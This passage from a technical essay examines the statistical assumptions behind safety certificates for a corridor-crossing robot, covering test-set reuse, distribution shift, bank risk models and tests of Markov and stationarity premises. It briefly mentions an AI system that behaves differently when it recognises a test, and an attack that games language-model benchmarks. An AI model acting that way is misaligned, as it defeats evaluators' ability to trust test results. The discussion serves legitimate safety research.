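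Dwork and colleagues give a simple way to bound the increase in error probability in that case. If the developers have received k bits of information about the data, their next attempt can depend on the data in at most 2ᵏ ways, so its error probability grows by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. For the robot, suppose the engineers hear only "pass" or "fail" and stop at the first pass. They can reach a tenth attempt only by hearing "fail" nine times, so ten attempts count as ten candidates listed in advance. Dividing δ by ten raises the certified bound only to 0.00075.

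Suppose instead that the engineers learn the certified bound after each attempt, as one of 100 possible values. There are then 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, possible histories before the tenth attempt. Correcting for all of them still raises the bound only to about 0.0013. But if the engineers have read the log itself, which holds two bits for each of 100,000 crossings, the same correction gives a half-width above 0.8, which is too wide for the guarantee to be useful.

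Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, apply this kind of counting to AI systems that modify themselves. A language model proposes changes to a system, and a verifier compares each new version with the current one on a fixed evaluation set. Under their method, REUSE, the language model learns only which version won, if any. The error allowance α is divided among all the histories that could occur. In round t, after p earlier replacements and with K candidates per round, each comparison receives

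α · wₜ · vₚ / ( C(t−1, p) · K^(p+1) ),

where C(t−1, p) is the number of ways to place p replacements in t−1 rounds, and the weights wₜ and vₚ each add up to at most one.

In their experiment, a language model spent 200 rounds adjusting a program that classifies forest cover, with up to eight proposals per round and 2,000 evaluation cases. The researchers ran each method 30 times and checked every accepted change on 50,000 separate cases. Accepting the best-looking proposal led to 75 changes that brought no improvement on the separate cases, almost a fifth of those accepted, while REUSE accepted no such changes. Dividing α evenly among the planned comparisons also avoided false improvements, but it blocked most real ones, so accuracy rose by only 2.35 percentage points, compared with 7.02 under REUSE. REUSE probably does better because it gives a much bigger share of α to early rounds, when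 large improvements are still available.

The final program under the careless method was about as good, with a gain of 7.04 points, but the evaluation set overstated that gain by 0.43 points, compared with 0.05 under REUSE. Data reuse therefore did little harm to the program but made the claim about its performance less accurate, which matters here because a certificate is such a claim. This evidence is from a single classification task, and some changes measured near zero may have the wrong sign because the separate cases are also a sample.

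*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) addresses the same problem in tuning language models, where developers often use the same benchmark examples to choose a prompt and to report its score. It proposes a procedure, based on repeated splits of the examples, that accounts for this selection.

Ordinary reuse of a test set often does less harm than the theory allows. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. One explanation is that competitors respond mainly to clear improvements on the best score so far, which reveal little about the test set. They prove that this protection weakens when a benchmark has several criteria, because a submission can be the best in many different ways. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set has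 to grow only with log k, where k is the number of submissions, but if the number of criteria grows like log k, the test set has to grow like √k.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks by submitting thousands of random rules for switching between two models and combining those that received favourable feedback. When the feedback showed whether any earlier submission had beaten the new one on every task, the attack produced a false winner in 95% of trials on average, compared with 49% when it showed only new overall records. They leave open how often normal development runs into this weakness. A safety verifier that reports separate results for collisions, slips and delays provides the first kind of feedback, which is richer, and an automated designer that optimizes against those results may behave more like the attack than like the competitors.

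## Checking whether the world will stay as it was

Even if the states, samples and analysis are all sound, the robot's 100,000 test crossings describe two floors as they were during the tests, while the certificate covers later crossings. The certificate therefore assumes stationarity, meaning that the transition probabilities do not change over time.

If the slip rate later rises from 2.09% to 5% in both corridors, the robot fails with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, more than three times the certified bound of 0.0007. Coverage still holds, because the uncertainty set contains the true slip rates during the tests. Extra test crossings would only have lowered the bound further, as with the unrecorded wet floors.

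Researchers call a difference between the conditions of data collection and those of use a distribution shift. The slip rate could reach 5% in at least four ways:

- Foot traffic gradually polishes the floors, so the slip rate drifts upwards over time.
- A customer installs the robot in another building, with smoother tiles or different users.
- The robots change the floors themselves. The engineers tested only a few, but a fleet of fifty leaves a film of rubber on which they all slip.
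- Someone who wants the robot to fail oils the floors, watches what happens and adapts.

The engineers' options depend on the cause of the change. Drift is gradual, so recent data stay useful for a while. A move to another building is scheduled, so the engineers can inspect the building first. A rubber film does not appear in tests with fewer robots, so they have to test at full scale, or include the film's thickness in the state and measure the slip rate at each thickness.

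An opponent is harder to deal with because he can coordinate his changes. Suppose oil raises the slip rate to 0.2, and he oils both corridors for the same 16% of crossings. The average slip rate is again about 5%, but the robot fails with probability 0.0068, almost three times as often as on two steadily slippery floors. An estimate of how often he strikes gives little protection, since he can strike more often once he sees that it works. The engineers have to allow for everything he is able to do, and a slip rate of 0.2 in both corridors gives a bound of 0.04. (An AI system that behaves differently when it recognises a test also breaks the link between test data and later use.)

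### Why a new policy is not a shift

Engineers often change a robot's policy after testing. A new policy changes how often the robot is in each state and how often it takes each action. It doesn't change the transition probabilities, because P(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ given that the robot takes action a in state s. This assumes that the states include everything, apart from the action, that affects what happens next.

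The main advantage of verifying through a model is that engineers can certify a policy the robot has never tried. With the moisture sensor, they could certify a policy of waiting for dry floors at no more than 5 failures in 100,000 crossings, although the robot had never waited in the tests. Without a model, they would have to try out the new policy. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) does this by running the changed policy from N starting points drawn from the conditions of use and counting the k runs that fail. The share of safe runs then follows a Beta distribution with parameters N−k and k+1. Certifying 5 failures in 100,000 at 99% confidence therefore requires about 92,000 new runs without a single failure, but the method doesn't depend on a correct state space.

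The advantage also requires a guarantee for each state and action separately. A guarantee that holds only on average over situations can fail under a new policy, as Mittal and Gupta (2026) showed in *Calibrated for Which Policy?* They took a published world model that predicts what a robot arm's cameras will register after a movement, and 192 recorded transitions from 15 episodes of picking, pushing and folding. Conformal prediction gave the model an error margin that should contain its actual error 90% of the time. They then resampled the transitions so that small movements dominated the calibration data and large movements dominated the test data. The model's errors tended to be larger for larger movements, and under the strongest shift the margin contained the actual error only 55.0% of the time.

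Giving more weight to the calibration records that resembled the test conditions restored coverage to about 91%. The true weights worked no better than weights a classifier estimated from the movements alone, without using any outcomes. Weighting reduced the effective number of calibration records from 500 to about 73, and capping the weights at five to limit this loss lowered coverage to 83.8%. Both data sets came from the same recorded transitions, so the physics could not change between them. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of choosing different actions and provides no evidence about changes in the physics, such as a floor becoming more slippery.

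### Neural world models away from their data

A new policy can also lead to states with no data. In those states, a model built from counts gives a probability interval from 0 to 1, but a neural network makes a definite prediction even if its training data contained nothing similar.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car that had to avoid two regions. The training data never showed the car entering one of them. For a route into that region, the world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position. A safety filter overrides actions that it predicts will lead to failure, so one relying on this model would have let the car drive into the region.

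Their remedy trains several networks to predict the next state and measures how much they disagree. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted situation as a failure and steers away from it. The researchers tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without toppling the top one. The world model had learned from 3,000 recorded attempts, and each method faced 1,000 random starting positions:

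| Method | Success without failure | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ordinary filter | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter with disagreement threshold | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The new filter had a third fewer failures than the ordinary one, but it intervened about five times as often. Conformal prediction sets the threshold, and the resulting guarantee limits false alarms in situations like those in the training data, but not how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses. Seo and colleagues also assume that no unknown disturbances occur during operation, which excludes the oiled floor.

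Even when the outside world stays the same, one part of a learned system can create a shift for another. Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin (2025), in *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?*, studied systems that predict from recent camera images whether a vehicle will still be safe some time later. A world model forecasts future images, and a separate network, the evaluator, classifies each forecast as safe or unsafe. The forecasts contain distortions that the evaluator didn't see in training. The researchers tested a simulated racing car, a simulated cart that balances a pole, and a small physical "donkey car" that had to stay in its lane. For each, they hand-labelled 500 strongly distorted forecasts and measured how often the evaluator classified an unsafe situation as safe:

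| System | Normal images | Distorted forecasts | Distorted forecasts, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.42% | 52.78% | 7.07% |
| Cart pole | 0.53% | 21.51% | 16.72% |
| Donkey car | 2.69% | 18.25% | 9.15% |

The adaptation method generates several altered copies of each image, such as rotations, and adjusts the evaluator without new labels until its answers for the copies are confident and agree. It helped the racing car much more than the cart pole, and it slightly raised the error rate on a mixture of normal and distorted cart-pole images. Mao and colleagues also attached conformal error bounds to the predicted probabilities of safety, and these contained the true errors about 96% to 99% of the time. However, the test data for that result came from the same distribution as the calibration data, so the reported coverage is little evidence about safety predictions in changed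 conditions.

### How much a change can add to the failure probability

When the transition probabilities themselves change, a general bound limits the effect on any event. Let ε be the largest amount by which the change alters the probability of any set of next states, over all states and actions. (This is the total variation distance.) Over H steps, the probability of any event then changes by at most Hε. To see why, imagine the old world and the new one running side by side under the same policy:

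1. Both start in the same state.
2. While they are in the same state, the two distributions over next states share at least 1−ε of their probability. We can therefore arrange the random draws so that both worlds make the same move with probability at least 1−ε.
3. The two worlds stay together for all H steps with probability at least (1−ε)ᴴ.
4. If they stay together, the event happens in both or in neither. Its probabilities in the two worlds can therefore differ by at most 1 − (1−ε)ᴴ, which is at most Hε.

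Bian and Abate derived the same expression for two similar states within one system. In reinforcement learning, the version for rewards is called the simulation lemma. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proofs add a new error at every step, even after the two worlds have separated. Suppose a system earns between 0 and 1 per step, each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, and ε is 0.05. The total reward cannot exceed 100, yet the usual lemma only limits the error to 495. Lobel and Parr lower the limit to 83 and construct two worlds that differ by exactly that much. *RECREG* (2026) still uses the simpler linear form in a proof about shields, programs that override unsafe actions during learning.

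For the robot, ε is 0.05 − 0.0209 = 0.0291 and H is 2, so Hε is 0.0582. Adding this to the certified bound gives 0.0589, almost 24 times the true failure probability of 0.0025. The sharper expression only reduces the added term from 0.0582 to 0.0574.

The bound is so loose because it has to cover every event, including "at least one slip". The probability of that event rises from 0.0414 to 0.0975, close to the largest change the bound permits. But an extra slip in one corridor causes a failure only if the robot also slips in the other, so the probability of a double slip rises by only 0.0021. The bound also grows with the length of the mission. For it to add no more than 0.0001 over 1,000 steps, ε could be at most one in ten million, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that about a physical environment.

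### What each repair needs from outside the data

Engineers who can run the verifier again should widen the uncertainty set instead, as they did for merged states. If each slip rate may rise by 0.0291 above its interval, the highest permitted rate is 0.0555 and the certified bound is 0.0031, slightly above the true value of 0.0025. The verifier's bound is tighter than the one from Hε because it uses the structure of the model, in which a single slip does no lasting harm. If the engineers accept a bound of 0.0014, twice the original, the widened set allows the slip rate to rise by 0.011, whereas Hε allows a change of only 0.00035.

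The new number is the largest change in any transition probability, and the test log contains no information about it. The engineers might get it by measuring friction on the most worn floor they can find. They could also limit the change by contract, requiring the customer to keep the floor's friction above a level at which the engineers have measured the slip rate.

If the change is gradual, specialists can put an upper limit on its speed. Suppose floor specialists are confident that wear raises the slip rate by at most 0.0025 a month, just enough to take it from 0.0209 to 0.05 in a year. Suppose also that the customer tolerates a failure probability of 0.001, which corresponds to a slip rate of 0.0316 in both corridors. That is 0.0052 above the top of the original interval, so the certificate expires after about two months.

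Even this is too generous if the tests took a long time. If the slip rate drifts during the tests, the interval describes its average over that time. If the engineers spread their crossings evenly over six months, the rate on the last day may be three months' drift above that average. That drift adds 0.0075 to the slip rate and raises the certified bound to 0.0011, so the certificate would already have expired when the tests ended. Discarding the first three months of data barely helps, because the smaller sample widens the interval. If the engineers make all 100,000 crossings in one month, the bound on the last day is 0.0008.

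The maximum rate of drift is supplied from outside. An engineer might estimate it from past changes, but this again assumes a form of stationarity, that future drift will be no faster than past drift. A sudden change, such as a burst pipe, would violate that assumption.

Reweighting suits a change in how often known situations occur. Suppose the new building's floors are wet in 25% of crossings instead of 10%, with the same slip rates on wet and dry floors as before. The average slip rate is then about 5%, and the robot fails with probability 0.0100. The engineers already have separate bounds of 0.048 for wet floors and 0.00005 for dry ones, so they can compute

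0.25 × 0.048 + 0.75 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.012

without a single new crossing. The number from outside is the share of wet crossings in the new building, which they can get from a moisture sensor or the cleaners' timetable. In general, reweighting needs the ratio between the new and old frequencies of every situation. It fails if the new tiles are also more slippery when wet.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) applies a related idea to robots that plan their way through traffic. While operating, its planner observes a quantity such as traffic density and generates synthetic data for the current value, using a model that has learned how behaviour varies with that quantity. The method adds a margin for differences between the synthetic data and reality. The paper reports safe behaviour under several kinds of shift, but only in a simulator. The method assumes that the observed quantity captures the shift,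 and it needs to be given a limit on the generator's error.

Conformal prediction can also tolerate some unknown change. It normally requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the past records and the new case is equally probable. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, dropped this requirement. The user gives each past record i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, fixed in advance. Coverage then falls short of its nominal level by at most

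Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole data set would change if record i and the new case swapped places. If the records are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of that record and the new case.

Under drift, it makes sense to give older records less weight. If each record counts 1% less than the one after it, and each step back in time adds 0.0001 to the distance, coverage falls by at most two percentage points. However, the effective sample size is then only about 200 records, however long the history. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) warns that coverage becomes erratic when the effective sample size is small. On Australian electricity data, Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far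 below the 90% target for a substantial period, while that of weighted intervals stayed close to it.

This repair suits small, unknown changes, whereas reweighting can handle large ones if the ratios are known. The number that must come from outside is the distance between past and future distributions, which nobody can measure for a case that hasn't occurred. For the robot, a crossing at the old slip rate and one at 5% differ by 0.056 in total variation. If all the records come from before the change, the guaranteed coverage of a 99% prediction set drops to 88%. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that when all past records share one distribution, the guarantee loses only the distance itself, which would leave 93%. *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) subtracts twice the average distance for independent records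 whose distribution drifts. All these bounds are much too coarse to certify a failure probability of 0.0025, though they may be good enough for a forecast that is allowed to be wrong one time in ten.

### Bank risk models in 2007

Banks made risk claims of this kind every trading day before the financial crisis. Their standard measure, value-at-risk (VaR), is a loss that the bank expects to exceed only with a stated small probability. At the 99% level, a bank should lose more than its VaR on two or three days a year, as the trade press article *Exceptions to the rule* explains. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) compares the daily VaR of five large US banks with their actual trading results. Three of the banks used historical simulation, which applies past market movements to the bank's current positions. The five banks' data went back between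 one and five years, about three on average. Historical simulation therefore assumes that tomorrow's movement comes from the same distribution as those of recent years.

Before June 2007, the banks' losses almost never exceeded VaR. In the crisis that followed, all five banks exceeded it on significantly more than 1% of days, and these days came in clusters. Over both periods combined, the rate did not differ significantly from 1% at four of the five banks. An auditor who looked only at the long-run average would have found little wrong with those four, even though nearly all the excess losses fell within the crisis.

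The Swiss bank UBS had an especially bad quarter, with losses exceeding the 99% level on 16 days, its first such days since 1998, according to FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter*. If each day had carried an independent 1% risk, the probability of so many in one quarter would have been below 10⁻¹⁷. The independence assumption was probably wrong as well. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* reported that Merrill Lynch admitted VaR had "significantly underestimated actual losses", and that Credit Suisse announced it would build higher correlations between assets into its models. Assets can fall together, just as two corridors can get wet together.

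UBS went on to write down about $42.8 billion in 2007 and the first half of 2008. Its biggest losses came from top-rated securities that it had considered almost free of risk, though they were backed largely by risky US mortgages. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) concluded that the bank's stress scenarios had been "far too optimistic" and that it had trusted its risk controls too much. But the regulator also blamed serious organisational weaknesses, because UBS didn't know how large its exposure was until August 2007, so distribution shift alone doesn't explain its losses. The trading records of the five US banks are better evidence, since they compare each bank's daily forecast directly with what happened.

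O'Brien and Szerszeń also tested GARCH models, which raise their forecast of volatility soon after large market movements. During the crisis, losses exceeded these models' VaR forecasts less often than they exceeded the banks' own, and without clustering, though still on more than 1% of days. The GARCH models overreacted to large one-day shocks, whereas the banks' methods underreacted, and two of them raised their VaR only very slowly throughout the crisis. A later version of the study, *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017), found that bank VaR had again become too cautious after the crisis.

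Risk models may also change the market they describe. Regulators can require more capital from a bank whose VaR performs badly, and this tends to happen when markets are already under stress. A Federal Reserve note (2021) warns that such requirements may worsen the stress and lead to further volatility. Many banks may also cut their trading at once when VaR rises. O'Brien and Szerszen found that different banks' VaR figures moved closely together during the crisis, but they attributed this mainly to the banks all adjusting slowly, not to them all reacting immediately to the market.

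## Testing the premises on the data

Engineers can check the log for signs of some broken premises before they issue a certificate. On the mopped floors, the five-state model predicts about 44 double slips in 100,000 crossings, but the log contains about 400. If the model were right, the count would vary between logs with a standard deviation of about 6.6, so 400 is more than 50 standard deviations above the prediction.

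Comparing the two counts is a statistical test. Its null hypothesis, the claim under test, is that a slip in the first corridor doesn't change the chance of a slip in the second. The engineers set a threshold so that, if the null hypothesis is true, the test raises an alarm on at most, say, 1% of logs. The test's power is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is false.

The test's power depends heavily on the amount of data. In 500 crossings, the model predicts 0.2 double slips, and the mopped floors produce 2 on average. Two double slips would occur in 2% of logs even if the model were right, so the engineers can't raise an alarm until there are three, which happens in only 32% of logs from the mopped floors. A robot that fails nine times as often as the model predicts would therefore pass the test about two times in three. With 4,000 crossings, the power rises to 99.9%.

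### The Markov property

Counting double slips is enough for the robot because the model has only one place where memory could matter. A model with many states, or with continuous positions and speeds, needs a more general test. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data*, proposed one for logged decisions. If the current state and action contain everything relevant, then the unpredictable part of the future is unrelated to the unpredictable part of the past. The test checks this as follows:

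1. Divide the recorded runs into groups and set one group aside. On the others, train a "forward learner" that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a "backward learner" that reconstructs the previous state and action from the current ones.
2. On the group set aside, multiply the forward learner's errors by the backward learner's errors from earlier in the same run. If the Markov property holds, these products average out to zero.
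3. Repeat this for each group, for several time lags and for many random transformations of the states, and take the largest average.
4. Simulate how large that maximum would be by chance, and reject the Markov property if the observed value is larger.

The transformations let the test detect effects of the past on the spread of the next state as well as on its mean. If the Markov property holds, the products average to zero even if only one of the two learners is accurate, which limits the effect of errors in the learners.

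If the test rejects, the analyst adds one more past step to the state and tests again, until a test passes. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends such tests to distinguish systems where adding a fixed number of past steps is enough from systems with a hidden state, where any fixed number may be too few.

Shi and colleagues tested their method on simulated diabetes patients whose blood glucose depended on the previous four hours. With 10 to 20 patients and eight weeks of hourly data, the false-alarm rate stayed close to its nominal level in almost all cases, and power grew with the number of patients. They also simulated a game with a hidden state, in which a tiger sits behind one of two doors and a listener hears it on the correct side 70% of the time. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the test rejected the Markov property in well over half of the data sets in almost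 all settings, but its power fell as the state included more past steps. An analyst who keeps adding past steps until the test no longer rejects may therefore stop because the test has become too weak.

The real data came from six people with type 1 diabetes, recorded over eight weeks. For states covering one, two, three and four hours, the p-values were 0, 0, 0.001 and 0.068. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. With a threshold of 0.01, Shi and colleagues chose four hours. Of the ten memory lengths they tried, four hours also gave the treatment policy with the best estimated value, −52.57, compared with −90.82 for one hour. The eight-hour policy had an estimated value of −54.85, and with only six patients, the difference between it and the four-hour policy could easily be noise.

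A successor test uses neural networks to learn the two conditional distributions. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compares it with an adapted version of the earlier test on simulated series in which each step depends on the previous three. When the state included all three steps, the Markov property held, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% should have rejected 5% of the time. For one linear model, the adapted test rejected 42% of series with 500 observations and 93% of those with 1,500, while the new test rejected between 4% and 6%. The comparison is a little unfair to the earlier test, which was designed for decision data rather than ordinary time series, but it shows that a test can produce far too many false alarms when applied to a new kind of data.

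On the diabetes data, the new test gave p-values of 0, 0.010, 0.030 and 0.240. Zhou and colleagues also chose four hours, which fits a threshold of 0.05. With the earlier threshold of 0.01, the procedure would have stopped at three hours or sooner, so the amount of memory in the model depends partly on a conventional threshold.

More data does not fully solve this. According to *Consistent Order Determination of Markov Decision Process* (2024), the order found by testing in sequence does not converge to the true one. A test with a fixed 5% false-alarm rate still rejects the correct order 5% of the time, however long the record. The paper proposes an estimator that does converge.

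It also points out that a popular shortcut, the Chapman–Kolmogorov test, is not equivalent to a test of the Markov property. The test compares the observed probabilities of moving from one state to another in two steps with those calculated from the one-step probabilities. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, writes down both results, then writes "heads" if they matched and "tails" if they didn't, and starts again. Any two entries in the record are independent, so the observed two-step probabilities match the calculated ones. Yet the first two entries in each group of three determine the third.

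*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) uses this shortcut to support a Markov model of how a language model moves between modes of reasoning. The model fitted the observed two-step probabilities better than it fitted shuffled sequences. This is weak evidence, because a sequence can have more structure than a shuffled one and still depend on states before the current one. The paper also directly compares models with one and two steps of memory, which is more informative, and the one-step model did better in most runs.

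The policy that gathered the data also affects the power. Mysore (2026), in *Prediction-Based Markov Violation Scores for Detecting Non-Markovian Observations in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the past improves predictions of the next observation. In one experiment, a controller had to balance a pole on a simulated cart without velocity readings, so the Markov property clearly failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score was 0.42 under a trained policy but only 0.002 under a random one. An engineer with only the random policy's log would have found almost no evidence of the violation, though a standard controller trained on those observations earned only 43 points out of 500. The score has no guaranteed error rates, and in eight of 16 other settings it fell as the violation grew.

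### Stationarity

A change-point test checks whether the probabilities changed at some point in the log. The simplest version splits the log at every possible point, compares the frequencies before and after each split, and takes the largest difference. The threshold for declaring a change has to allow for the number of splits tried.

Such a test can easily detect a large change during data collection. If the slip rate jumps from 0.0209 to 0.05 for the last 10,000 crossings, the difference is about 13 standard errors. Slow wear is much harder to detect. Suppose the slip rate rises by 0.0025 over the month of testing, the rate of wear that made the certificate expire after about two months. The two halves of the log then differ by only 0.00125 on average, with a standard error of 0.0009. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, comparing them detects the drift in about 28% of logs. No test on the log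 can detect wear that starts after the month of testing.

*Testing Stationarity and Change Point Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) develops a stationarity test for decision data collected in advance and applies it to a study of medical interns. A line of work described in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests whether the optimal Q-function has changed, then chooses which part of the data to learn from. The Q-function gives the expected future reward for each action in each state. Testing it suits learning a good policy, but a certificate requires the transition probabilities themselves to stay the same, and these can change without affecting the reward.

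Detecting several changes in one record is harder still. *Nonparametric Multi Change Point Detection for Markov Chains via Adaptive Clustering* (2026) describes this as an open problem for Markov chains when the analyst assumes no particular formula for the probabilities, and tries to solve it.

Some changes can't be found by observation alone. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) distinguishes them from changes that are merely hard to detect and argues for deliberate interventions. For example, if the robot always waits for dry floors, its log contains no information about a new floor polish that is slippery only when wet, so the engineers would have to send the robot across a wet floor.

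### Mixing

As noted earlier, a log too short to contain the slow changes makes the estimated mixing time too low. Hsu, Kontorovich and Szepesvári (2015), in *Mixing Time Estimation in Reversible Markov Chains from a Single Sample Path*, showed that it is still possible to construct a valid confidence interval without knowing the mixing time in advance. Their method requires a Markov chain that has finitely many states, settles into a single long-run distribution, and is reversible, meaning that a recording of it would have the same statistics played backwards.

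The longer version of the work, *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (2017), gives the length of record needed. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

1 / (π · g · ε²),

where π is the long-run share of time in the rarest state, g is the spectral gap, which measures how fast the chain forgets its starting point, and ε is the acceptable relative error in g. A moisture sensor turns the wet and dry spells into a chain of this kind. With wet spells of 111 crossings and dry spells of 1,000, π is 0.1 and g is 1/111 + 1/1,000 ≈ 0.01. Estimating g to within 10% then takes about 100,000 crossings. If the spells are a thousand times longer, it takes about 100 million.

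Without the sensor, the engineers see only slips, and the sequence of slips is not a Markov chain. They can still calculate the interval, but it is no longer valid. The method relies on the Markov property and the list of states instead of the known limit on the mixing time that earlier proofs required.

Later work removed some of these conditions. *Empirical and Instance-Dependent Estimation of Markov Chain and Mixing Time* (2019) covers non-reversible chains, but its confidence bounds can be undefined for short records. *Optimistic Estimation of Convergence in Markov Chains with the Average-Mixing Time* (2024) estimates how quickly the influence of a typical starting point fades, which can be easier than estimating this for the worst starting point.

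Khaleghi and Lugosi (2021), in *Inferring the mixing properties of an ergodic process*, do not assume the Markov property. They estimate mixing coefficients, which measure how strongly events before and after a gap in time depend on each other, and use them to test whether the sum of the coefficients over all gaps is below a chosen number. The process still has to be stationary and ergodic, which means that the frequency of every pattern settles at a constant. Their estimators converge to the right answer as the record grows without limit, but that doesn't give an error probability for 100,000 crossings.

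Every one of these methods relies on premises of its own:

| Method | Premise it checks | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Markov property | Independent runs, actions chosen from the current state alone, sufficiently accurate learners |
| Zhou and colleagues | Markov property | Stationarity, exponentially fast mixing, smooth distributions |
| Hsu and colleagues | Mixing time | Markov property, known finite list of states, reversibility |
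| Khaleghi and Lugosi | Mixing coefficients | Stationarity, ergodicity |

An auditor cannot establish every premise from the log, because the test of the Markov property relies on mixing and the interval for the mixing time relies on the Markov property. At least one premise has to come from knowledge of the system. Ryabko (2019), in *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series*, recommends assumptions simple enough to judge from the application. His main example is independence, because people can often tell whether a source of data produces independent results. An engineer who knows the test protocol can say whether each crossing used a different robot, but would have trouble saying whether mixing is exponentially fast.

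### A rare mode that no log will contain

Even a test with valid premises can't detect something that never happened in the data. This is less of a problem in the two-corridor example. If some rare condition during the tests pushed the failure probability above the certified bound of 0.0007, we would expect more than 70 failures in the log of 100,000 crossings, enough to notice easily.

Suppose instead that the building is longer, with five dry corridors and a slip rate of 0.001 in each, and that the robot fails only if it slips in all five. After 100,000 crossings, the usual calculation gives a certified bound on the failure probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹, or one failure in 65 billion crossings. But if, in one crossing in 100 million, a leaking machine has covered all five floors with oil and the robot slips in every corridor, the true failure probability is at least 10⁻⁸, about 650 times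 the bound.

Of all possible logs with 100,000 crossings, 99.9% contain no oily crossing. On those logs, every test gives the same result as it would if the oil didn't exist, so no test's chance of detecting the oil can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than 0.1 percentage points. The engineers would need 300 million crossings, or about 570 years at one per minute, for a 95% chance of recording at least one oily crossing.

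The difference comes from how the two bounds are derived. Multiplying five small slip rates gives a number far too small to check directly with 100,000 crossings, so the whole certificate depends on an assumption about events too rare to observe.

### What no test can decide

With more data, a test could eventually detect the oil. But for some premises, statisticians have proved that no valid test works without further assumptions.

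Ryabko gives the most general version. An analyst can't test a premise against the alternative that it fails in any way at all, because that alternative includes a world that was always going to produce exactly this log, and nothing in the log counts against such a world. The analyst can test the premise only against a narrower alternative, such as "the data are stationary but not independent", and that alternative is another assumption.

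The Markov property is a case of conditional independence. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) studied tests of the hypothesis that X and Y are independent given Z, using independent samples from a distribution with a joint probability density. For a Markov test, X would be the next state, Y the previous one and Z the present one. They proved that if a test's false-alarm rate is at most α for every such distribution that satisfies the hypothesis, its probability of an alarm is also at most α for every such distribution that violates it. The test therefore does no better than an alarm that goes off at random with probability α. This holds for every sample size, even if all the quantities lie within known limits.

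The reason is that no two samples share exactly the same value of a continuous Z. Any apparent link between X and Y could come from both depending on Z in some extremely irregular way, and finite data can't rule this out.

The theorem requires Z to be continuous. If Z has only a few possible values, the analyst can test for independence separately at each value, which is why the count of double slips works. Engineers who divide a continuous space into regions can also test whether the sequence of regions is Markov, although it often isn't, as the example of the point moving around a circle showed.

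For continuous states, assuming smoothness makes a useful test possible. Shah and Peters predict X from Z and Y from Z, then check whether the prediction errors are correlated. The false-alarm rate is approximately right in large samples if the product of the two mean squared prediction errors shrinks faster than 1/n. This is possible, for example, when the average values of X and Y change at a limited rate as Z changes. Shi and colleagues require essentially the same accuracy of their two learners, so their test already relied on a smoothness assumption. A test based on correlated errors can still miss dependence that produces no correlation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their test, and found that a version without it had less power in their experiments.

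**Means without bounds.** Shah and Peters also mention a 1956 proof by Bahadur and Savage that no useful test exists for whether a distribution has mean zero if we assume only that its mean is finite. A tiny probability of an enormous value can move the mean anywhere while leaving almost every sample unchanged. Suppose one crossing in a billion causes a billion euros of damage. That adds one euro to the average cost of a crossing, but 99.99% of logs with 100,000 crossings contain no such accident.

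Slip rates don't have this problem because a crossing either has a slip or doesn't, so the values lie between 0 and 1. For damage, the engineers need a cap on the cost of a single accident. If that cap is 10,000 euros, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the average cost to within about 55 euros on the usual data. If it is a billion euros, the margin is about 5.5 million. The cap has to come from outside the log, for instance from the value of everything the robot could break.

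Before moving a robot to a new building, engineers might compare a record from there with the test log and ask whether the same process produced both. In *An impossibility result for process discrimination*, Ryabko (2008) proved that no procedure answers this correctly for all stationary ergodic processes, even in the limit of unlimited data. The result still holds when the records are two independent sequences of zeros and ones from a smaller class, the B-processes (those that finite-memory Markov processes can approximate arbitrarily well in a certain sense).

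For any proposed procedure, the proof constructs a process on which the procedure fails. Two runs of the process look alike until the procedure outputs "same". Then a hidden switch, which stays in one position for a long time, can make the runs look different until the output changes to "different". Further switches operate on longer and longer timescales, so the output never settles. The slow wet spells caused trouble for the same reason, but the engineers could at least hope to record the longest ones.

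If the processes have a known, finite amount of memory and finitely many states, the timescales can't keep growing in this way, and comparing transition frequencies eventually gives the right answer. Ryabko notes that correct procedures also exist for independent draws and various other families with a fixed number of parameters. His book shows that an analyst can estimate a certain distance between two stationary ergodic processes even without such assumptions. But the analyst can't, in general, decide whether that distance is exactly zero.

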